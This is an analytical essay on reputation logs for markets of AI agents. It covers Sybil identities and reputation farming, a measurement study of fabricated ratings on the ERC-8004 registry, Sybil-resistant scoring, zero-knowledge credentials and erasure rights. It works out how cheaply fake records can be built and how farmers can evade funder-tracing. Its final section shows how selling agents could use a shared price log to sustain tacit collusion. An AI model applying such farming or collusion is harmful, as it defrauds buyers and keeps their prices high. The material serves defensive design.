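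Readers should not accept an excuse for missing history just because it is plausible. Suppose one agent in ten hides its record and the rest try to show theirs, but 10% of requests fail. Out of 100 agents, 10 are silent by choice and 9 because the request failed, so nearly half of the silent agents are honest. If a reader asks again and failures are independent, an average of 0.9 honest agents are still silent, and about 92% of the remaining silent agents are hiding something. The second request should go to the log or a mirror of it, because an agent that supplies its own entries can fake an outage.

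## Detecting fabricated entries and disposable identities

The owner of a freight agent can register a second agent under another name and have the two trade with each other. Both sign the terms, the payment network logs a real payment, and each reports that the other delivered. The entries are authentic, numbered and witnessed, but they are worthless as evidence because the money only moved between two accounts of one owner and nobody needed the work. The second name is called a Sybil identity, and building a record this way is called reputation farming. It lets agents add entries freely, which Pei showed can ruin cooperation when the log also contains errors.

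### The farmer's calculation

An attacker can profit from building fake histories for new identities when k × f is less than G, where f is the cost of a fake entry, k is the number of entries a new identity needs before others trust it, and G is what it can then gain by cheating.

Suppose a fake entry costs one cent, and readers trust any seller with 50 entries and at most three defections in the last 50 dealings. For 50 cents, an identity farmer can create a seller with a perfect record. The farmer can then use it to cheat four buyers, because the first three defections leave the seller in good standing. If each buyer pays $1 for work that is never done, the farmer makes a profit of $3.50.

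A patient farmer can even keep the same identity. After cheating three buyers, it logs 47 more fake deals to push those defections out of the window, then cheats three more. That takes about 16 fake entries per victim, so cheating is profitable whenever it gains more than about 16 cents per victim.

A seller of temperature readings that cost a fraction of a cent has no reason to fabricate entries. The danger comes when readers treat a record of tiny deals as evidence that a seller will be reliable in large ones. Requiring more entries, such as 500, doesn't help much, because a forger can run its script for longer while an honest newcomer has to find 500 real customers.

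### Fabricated ratings on a live registry

ERC-8004's registry shows what can happen when entries are nearly free. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and, a few days later, on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Ethereum's earlier draft required clients to get an agent's permission before rating it. The live version lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator rate it, even if they have never dealt with it. A dishonest agent can therefore no longer block complaints, but its owner can praise it from a second wallet (a blockchain account, which anyone can open for free).

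Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, covering about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. At most 1.3% of ratings on each chain came with any evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents normally accept.

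A new wallet needs some of its blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. To find reviewers who might share an owner, the researchers looked up which account first sent each reviewer that currency and traced these first payments back to a common source. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. If one account funded reviewers on two chains, the researchers put them in one group too. They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

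| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flagged shares are probably not exact counts of fakes. Strangers can share a first funder because they withdrew money from the same exchange or because a platform set up their wallets. The paper doesn't discuss exchange accounts. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that unchecked payment claims mean nothing. But 668 of the 669 payment references they traced led to the escrow account of a single marketplace, so some of these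 reviewers may be real customers with a common funder.

The largest groups are harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, or 74% of all ratings on that chain. Nearly three quarters of these ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The flagging method misses this group because a contract supplied the money.

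On Ethereum, the fake praise seems to have gone to agents that someone might hire. Of the agents with a valid registration and a declared service, 81% had ratings from flagged reviewers. When these agents also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered their scores by 15.9 points. On the other two chains, the flagged ratings slightly lowered scores, which looks more like automated filler than fraud.

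Xiong and colleagues also calculated how many ratings it takes to lift an agent's average above 90. If no rating can exceed 100, an agent with n ratings averaging m needs n(90 − m)/10 more ratings of 100. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two. The median agent on each chain needed only one, so the median cost is that of posting one rating. The live registry doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single extreme value can move any average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

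Among agents on Base that had received payments the researchers could trace, the median had earned $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there. At that price, the 50 fake entries in the earlier example would cost 14 cents. The $0.70 isn't the amount a farmer could steal, and the study doesn't measure whether anyone lost money.

The study recommends that the standard define a test for whether an agent is live, fix the units and range of each type of rating, and replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean. The standard should also limit each reviewer's influence, require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, and make ratings more expensive as their influence grows. A default filter should group reviewers by funder or by verified identity and cap the weight of each group.

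Some of these measures are weak on their own. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 ratings on average, so five fake ratings, which would cost about 1.4 cents in total, would usually be enough to control the median. Farmers could get around the cap on funders by sending each wallet its first money through an exchange. Requiring a payment helps only if the payment costs the farmer something.

The researchers disclosed their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper in response to the team's feedback. The team had already acknowledged in an earlier draft that Sybil attacks were still possible. Xiong and colleagues report that the independent services meant to rate the reviewers did not yet exist. The registry is also young, and OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of agents on Ethereum were inactive in June 2026. In a busier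 market, real ratings might make up a larger share of the total.

### Why a new name has to cost something

Besides farming to improve its record, an agent can whitewash a bad one by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free new names harm a community. In its model, agents meet at random, and after each round newcomers replace a share α of them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and anyone can take a new name for free. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

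If everyone threatens to defect forever after any defection, full cooperation lasts only until the first mistake. In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers cooperate with established agents even though those agents sometimes defect on them. A cheat that returns under a new name has to bear these losses again.

Friedman and Resnick calculate that in a large population with rare errors, making newcomers pay dues reduces the community's gains from cooperation by a fraction α/(2 − α), where α is the chance that an agent leaves in each round. The loss is 2.6% if agents last 20 rounds on average, but 14% if they last only four. Starting newcomers on small deals is less efficient in their model, because the gains from larger deals are lost, whereas established agents receive part of what newcomers lose in dues.

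The same reasoning works for the usual example, with b = 3, c = 1 and 20 expected encounters. An agent that cheats saves 1 now and, if it survives to the next round, starts again as a newcomer. To deter cheating, a newcomer's expected payoff must be lower than an established agent's by at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Established agents can create this gap by defecting against newcomers 36% of the time.

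However, dues also limit every other punishment, because an offender can escape by paying them again under a new name. An offender would lose 4.8 from three rounds of refusal, but rejoining takes only 1.05. The community would then have to detect every act of cheating to deter it, instead of 22%. To keep the required rate at 22%, it would have to charge every newcomer about 5, an eighth of the 40 that an honest agent earns over 20 encounters.

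Charging newcomers dues deters disposable identities only if agents meet at random. If agents can choose their partners, someone who farms identities can have a new one pay its dues to an old one and lose nothing.

Separate registries make whitewashing easier, because a bad record in one may not follow an agent to the next. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found no correlation between their scores on the two chains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, would link an agent's registrations to one main identity, and penalties would stay with that identity even after the agent removed a link. An owner could still start again with a new main identity.

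Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that checking whether every name belongs to a different owner is impractical without a central authority. One approach is to test resources, for instance by making every identity solve a computing puzzle. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 identities, and as any number if the tests don't all happen at the same time.

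Another approach is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker working alone, with resources for only one identity at a time, can exploit members that run their tests at different times. In a group of 100, it can show a different identity to each set of three members and get 33 accepted.

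### Scores that extra identities cannot raise

If a log can't keep Sybil identities out, it needs scores that extra identities can't improve. Suppose a reader, R, wants to compare an honest seller, T, with a Sybil farmer, F. R has bought successfully from P ten times and from Q six times. P has had five good deals from T, and Q has had four. F has made two real deliveries to P. It then registers three Sybil identities and, for each one, logs 50 fake deliveries to it and 50 from it.

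We can score a seller by counting its good deliveries, by counting its distinct customers, or by measuring how much trust can flow to it from R through the network of deals, where each link's capacity is the number of good deals between the two parties. T receives 5 through P and 4 through Q. F receives at most 2, because all of it must pass through F's link with P.

| Seller | Good deliveries | Distinct customers | Flow from R |
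|---|---|---|---|
| T | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| F before farming | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F after farming | 152 | 4 | 2 |
| Each of F's three Sybil identities | 50 | 1 | 2 |

The first two scores are symmetric, meaning they depend only on the pattern of deals, not on the agents' names. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that symmetric scores cannot resist Sybil attacks, because a farmer can register a twin for every agent in the log and copy all their deals among the twins. Each twin then gets the same score as its original, so the best seller's twin ties for first place. At Base's median price, copying all 122,798 ratings on that chain would cost about $330.

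The flow score avoids this because it starts from a particular reader. The twins have no links to R, so no trust reaches them. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls this kind of personalization necessary for a Sybil-proof reputation system.

Flow scores still let an agent gain extra credit by creating Sybil identities. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that no Sybil identity can score higher than its owner, but each can score just as high. F and its three Sybil identities each have a score of 2, so if R is willing to lose up to 2 to each of them, F can take 8 after earning only 2. R can prevent this by treating the link from P to F as a shared budget, so that risking more with one of the four leaves less to risk with the others. A farmer can't increase the capacity that honest agents extend to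 its identities by creating fake links among them. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to payments by AI agents.

The flow also limits theft but may not deter it. F can deliver honestly twice, get paid, and then cheat for the same amount. F can also bribe P to log fake deals, so readers' safety depends on the agents they rely on.

A more serious drawback is that different readers get different scores. A buyer that has never dealt with P or Q would give T a score of 0. Such differences are dangerous under stern judging, where disagreements spread. An operator can give everyone the same scores by publishing a list of trusted agents from which they all compute the flow. But whoever chooses the list then acts as the central authority that Douceur said was necessary, and a good seller whose customers have no link to the list gets no credit.

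### What each defence costs an honest newcomer

Every defence makes farming more expensive by requiring something of newcomers, most of whom are presumably honest. The table compares five defences for a deal in which a cheat could steal $10.

| Defence | What the farmer must put in | What the honest newcomer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of payment, with a 2% payment fee | $10 in fees on $500 of circular payments | Many small deals before anyone trusts it with $10 |
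| Stake | $10, which it loses if someone establishes the fraud | About 4 cents a month in interest at 5% a year, if it has $10 to lock up |
| Entry fee | $10 for each identity | $10, however few deals it makes |
| Weighting by independent counterparties | $10 worth of real work for established agents | No trust until an established agent deals with it |
| Identity binding | Another person or firm willing to register | Loss of privacy, and exclusion if it can't prove who it is |

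Proof of payment works only if the log checks that the money reached the rated agent, and if readers count the value of past deals instead of their number. With a 2% fee, the total that buyers have at risk across a seller's open deals should never exceed 2% of what the seller has been paid so far. A reputation farmer then spends at least as much on fees as it can steal. Honest sellers would pay the fee anyway, but their limit starts at zero. They can get around this by delivering before the buyer pays. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar custom among people who traded *Magic* cards online, where the trader without a reputation sent their card first.

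Stakes cost honest agents little if they have the money. Each open deal needs its own stake, because a single $10 stake won't deter an agent that can cheat five buyers at once. Somebody also has to decide who was at fault. In the discussion thread for Ethereum's standard, the builder of a service called AgentBond describes agents that lock up money before accepting work, with two out of three reviewers deciding any dispute. If anyone can become a reviewer, a farmer can register some of its identities as reviewers too. A dishonest buyer can also make a false claim on an honest newcomer's stake, and a small firm has more reason to worry about that than about the interest it loses on the stake.

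Friedman and Resnick count it as an advantage of entry fees over stakes that fees need no judge. But a fee high enough to deter the richest cheats keeps out poorer agents and those that expect to make only a few deals. An agent that expects to earn $2 on each of four deals won't pay $10 to join. Sharing the fees among members doesn't solve this, because short-lived agents may leave before they recover what they paid, and others may stay only to collect their share.

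Weighting by independent counterparties requires no money, but it favors sellers that already know someone in the market. Counting distinct customers isn't enough, since three of F's four customers in the example were its own identities.

Binding each agent's identity to its owner comes closest to solving the problem, because a refusal to deal with the agent then applies to the owner under any new name. Binding can also place little burden on honest agents, especially if they use credentials that limit each holder to one identity without revealing who the holder is. Someone farming identities may still borrow or buy other people's, so binding limits the supply of identities but doesn't guarantee that each person controls only one.

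An operator can use different defences for different agents. A rich newcomer could post a stake, a registered firm could prove its identity, and an agent with neither could start with small deals in which it delivers first. The operator should test each route by trying to build up a false record on its own log. If its testers can get an identity into good standing for less than it could then steal, that route is too cheap.

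## Proving a good record without revealing it

Tracing funders, counting distinct customers and measuring the flow of trust all require readers to see who dealt with whom, which many owners won't want strangers to see. Even a single payment can reveal a lot. *x402* is a standard that lets programs pay each other over the web. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that each payment request carries a resource address, a description and a reason in plain text. The agent sends these to the seller's server and to a central settlement service.

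A log of every deal a freight agent makes would show its customers and prices, the routes on which it is short of space, and the hours at which it buys. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an agent's activity on a blockchain leaks its owner's intentions, portfolio and trading strategy. The owner would object because rivals could undercut it, and the customers could object that they never agreed to appear in the log.

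### Why removing names is not enough

Pseudonyms don't keep an agent's record private. A rival can buy one reading from the agent, see the pseudonym on the log entry and look up the agent's other deals. Free text can also reveal who wrote it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) used language models to re-identify pseudonymous Hacker News users with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours.

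Traffic patterns can reveal what task agents are doing even when their messages are encrypted. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic of agents collaborating on nine kinds of task. A classifier that saw only the endpoints, timing, size and direction of messages identified the right task 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Using fresh identifiers for every interaction made almost no difference, because timing and size carried most of the information. Accuracy fell to chance only when the agents combined fresh identifiers with messages of constant size sent on a fixed schedule. Timestamps and amounts in a public log would probably reveal similar information.

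If fresh names keep others from connecting an agent's deals, they also keep its next partner from looking up its record. The agent therefore has to prove something about a record that nobody else can assemble.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed a solution in *Security without Identification* (1985). People would use a different pseudonym with each organisation, and could obtain a credential under one pseudonym and show it under another without the organisations being able to link the two. The scheme relied on Chaum's earlier invention of blind signatures, in which an issuer signs a document without seeing it, as if through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

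Later credentials use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. For example, an agent's secret could be 7 and its public value 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. To prove that it knows the secret, the agent picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 5. The agent computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends 5, the remainder when 38 is divided by 11. It can do this because the remainders of powers of 2 divided by 23 repeat every 11 powers. The verifier checks that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder, 9, when divided by 23.

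An agent that doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to one challenge but not to two, because correct answers to two different challenges would reveal the secret. The verifier learns nothing about the secret, because it could have produced an identical-looking exchange alone by choosing the challenge and answer first and calculating the opening number from them. Anyone can find the 7 here by trial and error, so real systems use numbers with about 77 digits.

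Proofs about a record also need a commitment, which is a fingerprint of a value mixed with a random number. The commitment hides the value and prevents its owner from later claiming that it stood for a different one. With some commitments, anyone can use a public limit and a commitment to a hidden number to compute a commitment to the limit minus the number. If an agent proves that neither the hidden number nor this difference is negative, it has proved that the number is within the limit.

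Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, measured such proofs for 32-bit numbers. Each proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. An agent could use one to show that it has defected fewer than three times. But Gopalakrishna stresses that the proof covers only the committed number and does not show that the number is correct. An agent that has defected ten times could commit to zero.

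Someone other than the agent could record its numbers. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (2025) describes a file-sharing system in which an operator tracks how much each user uploads and downloads. It proposes storing commitments to these totals on a blockchain, so that users can prove they are above a threshold without revealing the totals. Agents that belong to strangers may have no operator they all trust to do this.

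### A protocol for proving a clean record

Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) built *zk-promises*, a system in which users hold their own records but can change them only as a published program allows. Their prototype keeps a reputation score for anonymous Wikipedia editors. Since the program can contain any rule, we can adapt the system to let an agent prove that it defected fewer than three times in its last 100 entries and left none out.

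1. **Commitment.** The agent keeps a private file containing the outcomes of its last 100 deals, a list of tickets for deals that still await an outcome, the time of its last check and a random one-time tag. It posts a commitment to this file in the log.
2. **Proof.** To start a deal, the agent adds a new ticket to the list, replaces the tag and posts a commitment to the new file. It also publishes the old tag and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the log contains a commitment to a file with that tag, that the new file follows from it by the rules, that it has fewer than three defections, and that the agent has recently checked all its tickets. The Merkle proof stays inside the zero-knowledge proof, so nobody learns which commitment is the agent's.
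3. **Outcome.** The partner receives the ticket and, after the deal, posts it with an encrypted verdict. The ticket doubles as a signature key that only this partner can use.
4. **Update.** The agent looks up each ticket. If there is a verdict, it drops the oldest of its 100 outcomes, adds the new one, removes the ticket and posts a new commitment with a proof that it did this correctly. If there is no verdict, it must prove that too, and the ticket stays on the list.

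The one-time tag stops an agent from reusing an old file. Suppose an agent with two defections cheats again, then tries to discard the file with the new ticket and use the previous one. It already published the previous file's tag when it started the deal, and the log's operator rejects any tag that appears twice. The only file it can still use contains the ticket, so it can't prove a recent check without applying the verdict.

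An agent can still cheat several partners before it has to check again. Shih and colleagues suggest a check every 24 hours, which is too long for an agent that makes hundreds of deals a day. The program could also cap the number of open tickets. In the usual example, an agent that cheats on four deals at once saves 4 but loses 4.8 from three rounds of refusal, so a cap of four would be enough, while a larger cap would need a harsher penalty.

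The threshold is a separate choice. Fewer than three defections in 100 deals is too strict for honest agents with a 2% error rate, and a limit of five would suit them better. The program can also ignore old entries, and readers cannot override this because they never see the entries.

### Making an agent accept a bad entry

People who receive anonymous payments have good reason to collect them, but an agent has no reason to collect a bad entry on its own record. The verdict on a deal may also come long afterward, when the agent has disconnected. Designers have dealt with these problems in three main ways.

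One approach is to let a trusted party unmask offenders. *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka et al., 2026) describes a network protocol in which senders stay anonymous as long as they keep to a contract that the receiver has published. If a message breaks the contract, a party called the verifier identifies its sender. The contract has to be a rule that a computer can apply to the message, such as a ban on certain words. The protocol might work for late deliveries, but it can't determine whether a seller invented its temperature readings. It also assumes that the verifier and a majority of the computers that relay the messages are honest.

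*BLAC* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2010) is designed so that nobody has the power to unmask users. Each user has a secret key x and leaves a ticket with the service at every visit. The ticket contains a random number s and a tag, which is a hash of s and the service's name, raised to the power x. Nobody can work out x from the ticket or tell that two tickets came from the same user. If the service later objects to what a user did, it adds that user's ticket to a public blocklist. Everyone who returns must prove in zero knowledge that fewer than a set number of the tickets on the list are theirs, so the service learns only whether they passed.

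The service can therefore punish behavior that no program could judge. *BLACR* (Au, Kapadia and Susilo, 2012) added positive and negative scores, and heavier penalties for repeat offenders. In both systems, however, users have to prove something about every entry on the list, so the work grows with the total number of offenses. Tsang and colleagues measured about 0.27 KB of proof per entry. If a market has a million deals a day and 2% go wrong, the list grows by 20,000 entries a day, adding 5.4 MB to every proof each day. *BLACR* reduces the work for regular users by giving them a signed pass that covers the old part of the list. Another system, PEREA, checks only each user's last 5 to 15 visits, so an offense goes unpunished if the service hasn't reported it by then.

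The tickets in the protocol above are a third approach, which Shih and colleagues call callbacks. Each agent checks only its own tickets, so its work doesn't depend on how much others cheat. Shih and colleagues delete a ticket that expires without a verdict, which treats silence as approval. In a market, this would make it cheap to bribe a victim to stay silent, so the program should count an expired ticket as a gap in both parties' records.

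| Design | How a bad entry takes effect | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasking (Lacan) | The verifier names the offender | The verifier, and most of the relays |
| Blocklist (BLAC) | The offender can't prove that it is off the list | Services to list only real offences |
| Callbacks (zk-promises) | The agent must apply the verdict before its next proof | Partners to report honestly, and the log's operator to show everyone the same entries |

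Blocklists and callbacks both need someone to limit each user to one credential. In the callback design, witnesses can check that everyone sees the same log. But the proof system that Shih and colleagues use may also need a trusted setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from it could forge proofs. Agents must also connect through an anonymising network, or their internet addresses will identify them. An agent's own file lists its open tickets, so a thief or court that obtains the file can identify the agent's recent deals.

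### Proof times and sizes

| What the proof shows | Time to create | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden 32-bit number is within a limit (Gopalakrishna) | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| None of 400 blocklisted tickets is the user's (BLAC) | 730 ms | 460 ms | about 108 KB |
| The user's record is good enough and its tickets checked (zk-promises) | 372 ms | 2.8 ms | 568 bytes |
| The same, plus checking one ticket (zk-promises) | 829 ms | 2.8 ms | 708 bytes |

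The times come from different machines: one virtual processor core for Gopalakrishna, a dual-core desktop from the 2000s for BLAC, and an eight-core desktop from 2021 for zk-promises. The zk-promises figures are for a log that can hold about four billion verdicts. A file with 100 outcomes would probably take somewhat longer than the scores Shih and colleagues tested.

Checking tickets in batches takes about 343 ms per ticket, so an agent needs roughly 0.7 seconds of computing per deal. One such machine can handle about 120,000 deals a day. If eight cores cost 32 cents an hour to rent, each deal costs about 0.006 cents, which is affordable unless the deal is worth very little.

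A more awkward limit is that each file has only one valid version at a time. If an owner runs 1,000 copies of an agent, the copies have to take turns updating one file or keep separate records. The software also isn't ready for use. The code release for zk-promises (2025) includes a warning that the code is full of security holes and suitable only for measuring performance.

### What readers lose

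A reader who learns only that an agent has fewer than three defections can't tell whether it refused to help cheaters or cheated honest partners. The program therefore has to classify each defection as justified or unjustified when it adds the outcome to the file. It can do this with three bits per deal, which record what the agent did, what its partner did, and whether the partner could prove its good standing at the start. The program would then ignore defections against partners that had no proof. If the file stores all three bits, 100 deals take up only 300 bits, and the community can later apply a different assessment rule to the same deals. However, individual readers can't apply their own rules, and outsiders can't recheck past verdicts.

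Some verdicts can't be written as rules in a program, such as Gopalakrishna's example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. A language model could decide, but proving that the model ran correctly takes far too long. Work that Gopalakrishna cites puts it at about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A judge would therefore have to rule before the outcome enters the file, and the parties would have to trust that judge.

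Full histories are harder to reconcile with privacy, because a reader who traces one refusal back through them sees the conduct of agents that took no part in the deal. Using a bit for the partner's standing avoids exposing those agents, because the partner's proof already accounts for how the partner treated others and whether they had proofs at the time. This works only if everyone uses the same program.

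Hiding counterparties also hides fraud. A reputation farmer can still use fake deals to push its defections out of the last 100 entries, and readers can no longer trace the funders. Cryptographic credentials can let a holder prove that its good ratings came from different users while everyone stays anonymous, but these proofs still fail if one party controls many users. Similarly, a buyer that falsely accuses every seller would stand out in a readable log, but not when its verdicts are encrypted and unlinkable.

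Readers can also learn too much by combining answers. A buyer that asks whether an agent has fewer than three defections, then fewer than two, then fewer than one, can work out the exact number. An unusual question can also identify an agent, since only one may have made over 900 cold-chain deals without a defection. The operator should therefore allow only a short list of standard questions.

### One credential for each owner

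An anonymous agent with a bad record could start a new record, so somebody has to limit each owner to one. Tsang and colleagues give this job to a group manager, which checks the applicant's identity and issues a credential without learning its secret key. The manager knows who has joined but can't connect any member to its later visits. Tsang and colleagues don't try to solve the problem of people who join under several identities. *Differential Trust* (2026), which covers credentials backed by financial stakes, likewise concludes that practical protection from Sybil attacks needs outside limits on how many credentials each entity gets.

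Governments already limit identities in this way. The dissertation *Zero-knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* includes a method for creating anonymous credentials from existing government-issued documents. The EU is introducing digital identity wallets, and Gopalakrishna notes that the regulation behind them calls for member states to integrate privacy-preserving technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs. In *SoK*, Bormann and Lehmann (2026) survey the anonymous credentials available for these wallets.

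For AI agents, the credential should belong to the owner, and all of the owner's agents should use it. A company with 20 subsidiaries might still get 20 credentials. A dishonest issuer could also create as many as it liked, so issuers should publish how many they have issued, and auditors could compare that number with the company register.

A user can also escape a bad record by claiming to have lost a credential and asking for a replacement. Tsang and colleagues suggest making the replacement linkable for a while, so that services can recognise the user from visit to visit. This period would get longer each time the same user asked for another replacement.

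### Erasure rights and append-only logs

Permanent logs conflict with data protection law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain cases, for example when the holder no longer needs it for its original purpose, with exceptions such as data the holder must keep by law. Companies don't have this right, but a log of agents' deals would contain data about sole traders, private customers and employees who approve payments. Removing an entry from a hash chain or Merkle tree makes the later hashes fail to match.

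The simplest answer is to keep personal data out of the log. The parties store each entry themselves, along with a long random number, and the log holds only a hash of the two combined. Without the random number, a reader could guess the contents by hashing possible values and comparing the results with the log. There are only a billion possible order values up to $10 million, counted in cents, and a graphics card can hash them all within seconds. To erase an entry, the parties delete it along with its random number. The hash stays in the log and every other proof still works. Whether that hash still legally counts as personal data may depend on whether anyone kept a copy of the entry.

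Storing entries off the log gives a dishonest operator an excuse to delete evidence. A redactable log reduces this risk by hashing each field of an entry separately, with its own random number, and then hashing the results together. The operator can then delete a customer's name and its random number but keep the outcome and the time. Since the hash of the name remains, the hash of the whole entry doesn't change.

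Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds to NovaFabric's files a signed statement certifying that a secret was removed, without revealing the secret. In tests, the repaired software removed all 14 types of planted password and key and kept all nine harmless decoys. But whoever holds the signing key can certify something false, and no later check would detect it.

Another approach uses a chameleon hash, which lets the holder of a secret key replace an entry with a different one that has the same hash. This makes erasure easy, but it also lets the key holder rewrite history unnoticed, which the log was supposed to prevent. Splitting the key among several independent parties would help, as long as they don't collude.

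Zero-knowledge records fit data protection law better than readable ones. The GDPR requires data minimisation, which means processing no more personal data than the purpose needs. When a partner needs only a yes or no, a zero-knowledge proof gives it that answer without the history behind it. Agents can also delete the details of a deal as soon as they have applied its verdict.

A conflict remains at the issuer, because an owner with a bad record who could have their enrolment erased could enrol again with a clean file. The issuer therefore has to remember at least that the owner already has a credential, and it would have to argue that it still needs this information to prevent fraud.

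## Keeping shared records from supporting price collusion

Privacy is one reason to keep prices out of a shared log. Another is that sellers can use a record of one another's prices to keep those prices high.

Suppose four agents sell temperature readings. A job costs a seller 1 and is worth 2.5 to the buyer, and four buyers arrive each round. Competition should push the price down towards 1. If all four sellers charge 2.5 instead, each makes one sale per round and earns 1.5. A seller that charged 2.49 would win all four buyers and earn almost 6, and this temptation usually breaks such arrangements. The sellers can deter it the way honest agents deter cheats. They read the log, and when one of them cuts its price, the others retaliate by selling at cost. The same entries that show who cheated a customer also show who gave a customer a discount. Economists call the arrangement tacit collusion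 if the sellers keep it up without agreeing to it.

### How quickly sellers must notice a price cut

Let π be the total profit per round at the high price, shared equally by n sellers. A seller that keeps to the high price expects to earn π/n in every round, or π/(n(1 − δ)) in all. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole π for L rounds, until they notice and drop their prices to cost. After that, nobody earns anything. The undercutter's total is π(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)), which equals π(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good when 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^L, or

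δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | δ needed if rivals notice after 1 round | δ needed if they notice after 6 rounds | Longest lag the cartel survives at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.891 | 13 rounds |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.953 | 5 rounds |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.983 | 2 rounds |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.991 | 1 round |

At δ = 0.95, the four sellers can therefore hold the price at 2.5 if a price cut shows up within five rounds, but not if it takes six. A log that publishes prices immediately reduces the lag to one round, which is short enough for as many as 20 sellers to do the same.

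### When information helps a cartel and when it hurts

George Stigler argued in 1964 that the main problem for a cartel is secret price cuts. Sellers rarely see a rival's discount, so they infer it from the customers they lose. Stigler considered sealed bidding ideal for catching price cutters when officials later open the bids in public and reveal every bidder's name and price. A log that sellers can read exposes price cuts in the same way, for every deal it records.

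In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel that lacks such information. Its firms see only a market price that also moves with random demand, so they can't tell whether a low price comes from a rival's cheating or from weak demand. They have to respond to every low price with a period of competition, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. As a result, price wars break out even when nobody has cheated.

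We can estimate what a log would be worth to the four sellers in a simplified version of this model. Suppose that no buyers appear in 5% of rounds, and that a seller with no sales can't tell whether a rival has undercut it. With δ = 0.95, the sellers must fight a price war of at least five rounds after every round without buyers to deter cheating. These wars reduce their expected profit by about 18%. With a public record of prices, they would know that nobody had cheated and could skip the wars.

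More information can also hurt a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, discuss several recent cartels that worked to keep their members' actions private. They argue that better information helps a member plan a more profitable betrayal. An earlier version of the paper applies this to cartels that follow the home-market principle, in which each firm mostly keeps to its own territory. Suppose one freight firm serves Lyon and another serves Paris. If the Paris firm can see demand and prices in Lyon, it knows which week to enter that market and how much to charge. The Lyon firm will notice the entry from its own lost sales, so it has little need for a log. Transparency does help such cartels when demand is volatile, because firms then have more trouble interpreting their own sales.

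*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) describes a real bidding ring that hid the planned winning bid from the members that were supposed to lose. If a job costs 60 and the chosen winner will bid somewhere between 90 and 100, a member that knew the exact bid could go just below it and earn 35 on average, while one that didn't know it would do best to bid 90, which earns only 30.

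Stigler's reasoning seems to apply better to agent markets where many small buyers can switch between sellers and discounts are private. Sugaya and Wolitzky's seems to apply better where sellers have divided up the customers and can each see for themselves when a rival poaches one. In those markets, taking prices out of the log won't break up the cartel. Firms accused of price fixing sometimes argue that they shared too little information to have colluded, and Wolitzky explains in MIT News why that defence is weak.

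### What happened when governments published prices

In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, presumably hoping that buyers would shop around. Within a year, average prices of these grades had risen by 15–20%. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They concluded that publication had let the firms compete less intensely.

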